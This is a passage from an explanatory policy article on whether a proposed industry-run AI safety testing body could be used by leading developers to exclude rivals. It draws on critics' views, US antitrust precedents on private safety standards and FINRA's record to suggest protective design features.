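If Anthropic's draft bill includes the mandatory tests and blocking power that it asked for in July, officials rather than competitors would make the final decision. An official has no rival product to protect, and a developer can usually challenge an official decision in court. But the government could keep a model off the market by itself, while the Authority would need help from customers or cloud companies.

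### The case for and against

In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to letting those companies decide who writes them and who takes part. Cohere competes with all three of the Authority's founders, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the dispute, and his company is also the kind of rival that a biased standard would hurt.

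Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, warned of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He was mainly criticising donations from people close to OpenAI and Anthropic to groups campaigning for stricter rules, rather than the Authority. His warning is more credible because he invests in Anthropic and was criticising something that could make his own shares more valuable, although his firm also invests in other technology companies that might suffer.

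Other critics want the government to do this work. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is foolish to reject regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design the alternative. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves, and that somebody also has to set measurement standards and make companies fix the problems testers find.

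Bogen's point leads to the hardest problem in designing the Authority. The power to affect whether a model is released might let the Authority prevent a disaster or block a competitor. Without that power, it will do little for safety and can hardly exclude anyone.

The defenders' best argument is that testing requires the industry's expertise. Hassabis thinks AI is progressing so fast that testing has to keep adapting, and the people and computers needed for that are expensive. The doubts about CAISI's resources support his view. Most people who know how to test a frontier model work for a developer or have worked for one, so even a government agency would need the industry's help.

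A certificate could also help entrants if AI customers become as wary of small suppliers as websites did under the GDPR. If customers trusted the Authority, its certificate could give an unknown developer some of the credibility that OpenAI already has. That would work only if small developers could get certified as quickly as the founders and at an affordable price.

### Safety standards in court

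American courts have heard cases about companies being excluded through private standards for decades. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a company alleged that a gas industry association had refused its burner a seal of approval after unfair tests that its competitors influenced. Gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. In AI, cloud companies could similarly refuse to host uncertified models. Google, one of the Authority's founders, sells access to other developers' models through its cloud business.

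*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel had entered the market with a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the code and helped obtain an official letter implying that the device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salespeople used the letter to discourage customers. The Supreme Court held the engineering society liable, but by then Hydrolevel had gone out of business.

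*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a new plastic tubing for electrical wires, which steel manufacturers feared would replace their own tubing. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving plastic tubing in its electrical code, which many governments adopt as law. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million before trebling, and the Supreme Court ruled that the immunity for lobbying governments did not protect the steel companies. The steel companies had argued that burning plastic could release toxic fumes, so the dispute included a real safety question.

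These cases prove that competitors have used safety standards to keep out new products, but they don't show how often, because fair standards rarely lead to lawsuits. The remedy is also slow. The Supreme Court's decision came eight years after the 1980 vote on plastic tubing, and an AI developer could go through many generations of models in that time.

Under *Allied Tube*, a private body is also not always worse for rivals than a public one. If the Authority were a government agency, companies could generally lobby it for a biased standard without breaking antitrust law. Rivals would gain official oversight but lose the chance to sue over the lobbying. A private body with a broad antitrust exemption would give them neither official oversight nor the chance to sue.

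### Small firms under FINRA

FINRA is subject to much stronger outside control than the Authority would be under the reported plan. Most brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals from firms that FINRA turns away. Federal law also forbids FINRA rules that burden competition unnecessarily. FINRA's board has three seats for small firms, one for mid-sized firms and three for large ones, and more directors come from outside the industry than from inside.

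Even with these protections, many small brokers have disappeared. FINRA had about 5,000 member firms when it began in 2007 and about 3,300 at the end of 2023. Around nine in ten members are small.

This is weak evidence that FINRA drove brokers out. The number of brokers was already falling before 2007, and the financial crisis and lower commissions hurt small firms. Many brokers also moved into investment advice, which FINRA does not regulate. Some may have wanted to escape its rules, while others were following their customers. There is no similar group of American brokers without a self-regulator to compare them with.

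### Designs that would protect rivals

The precedents suggest several features that would make it harder to use the Authority against rivals:

- No group of competitors should control the vote, and people who join just before a vote should not take part in it. Either rule could have changed the result on plastic tubing.
- Tests should measure results and leave the method open. An open-weight developer could pass a test of whether its model helps a novice make a biological weapon, perhaps by removing dangerous training data. It could not meet a requirement to monitor every user.
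- Every developer should face the same deadlines and have access to more than one approved tester.
- A developer that fails should be able to appeal to someone outside the industry, as brokers can.
- Founders' existing models should have to pass the same tests as new ones.

Reports of the plan mention none of these protections, but its founders had not finished designing it. Outside oversight is probably the most important, because the members could later weaken any protection they alone controlled. Appeals and a choice of testers would not make testing less strict, but judging results instead of methods might, if the tests missed dangers that user monitoring would have caught.

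An antitrust exemption could also be limited to sharing information about incidents and dangerous capabilities, not prices, customers or release dates, and it could expire after a few years. Congress passed a limited law in 2004 that reduces the damages standards bodies can face, provided they notify the government and follow open, balanced procedures, but does not protect the companies that take part. If the same rules applied to AI, the Authority would face less risk when setting tests, and Cohere could still sue Google, OpenAI or Anthropic for triple damages if they rigged a test.
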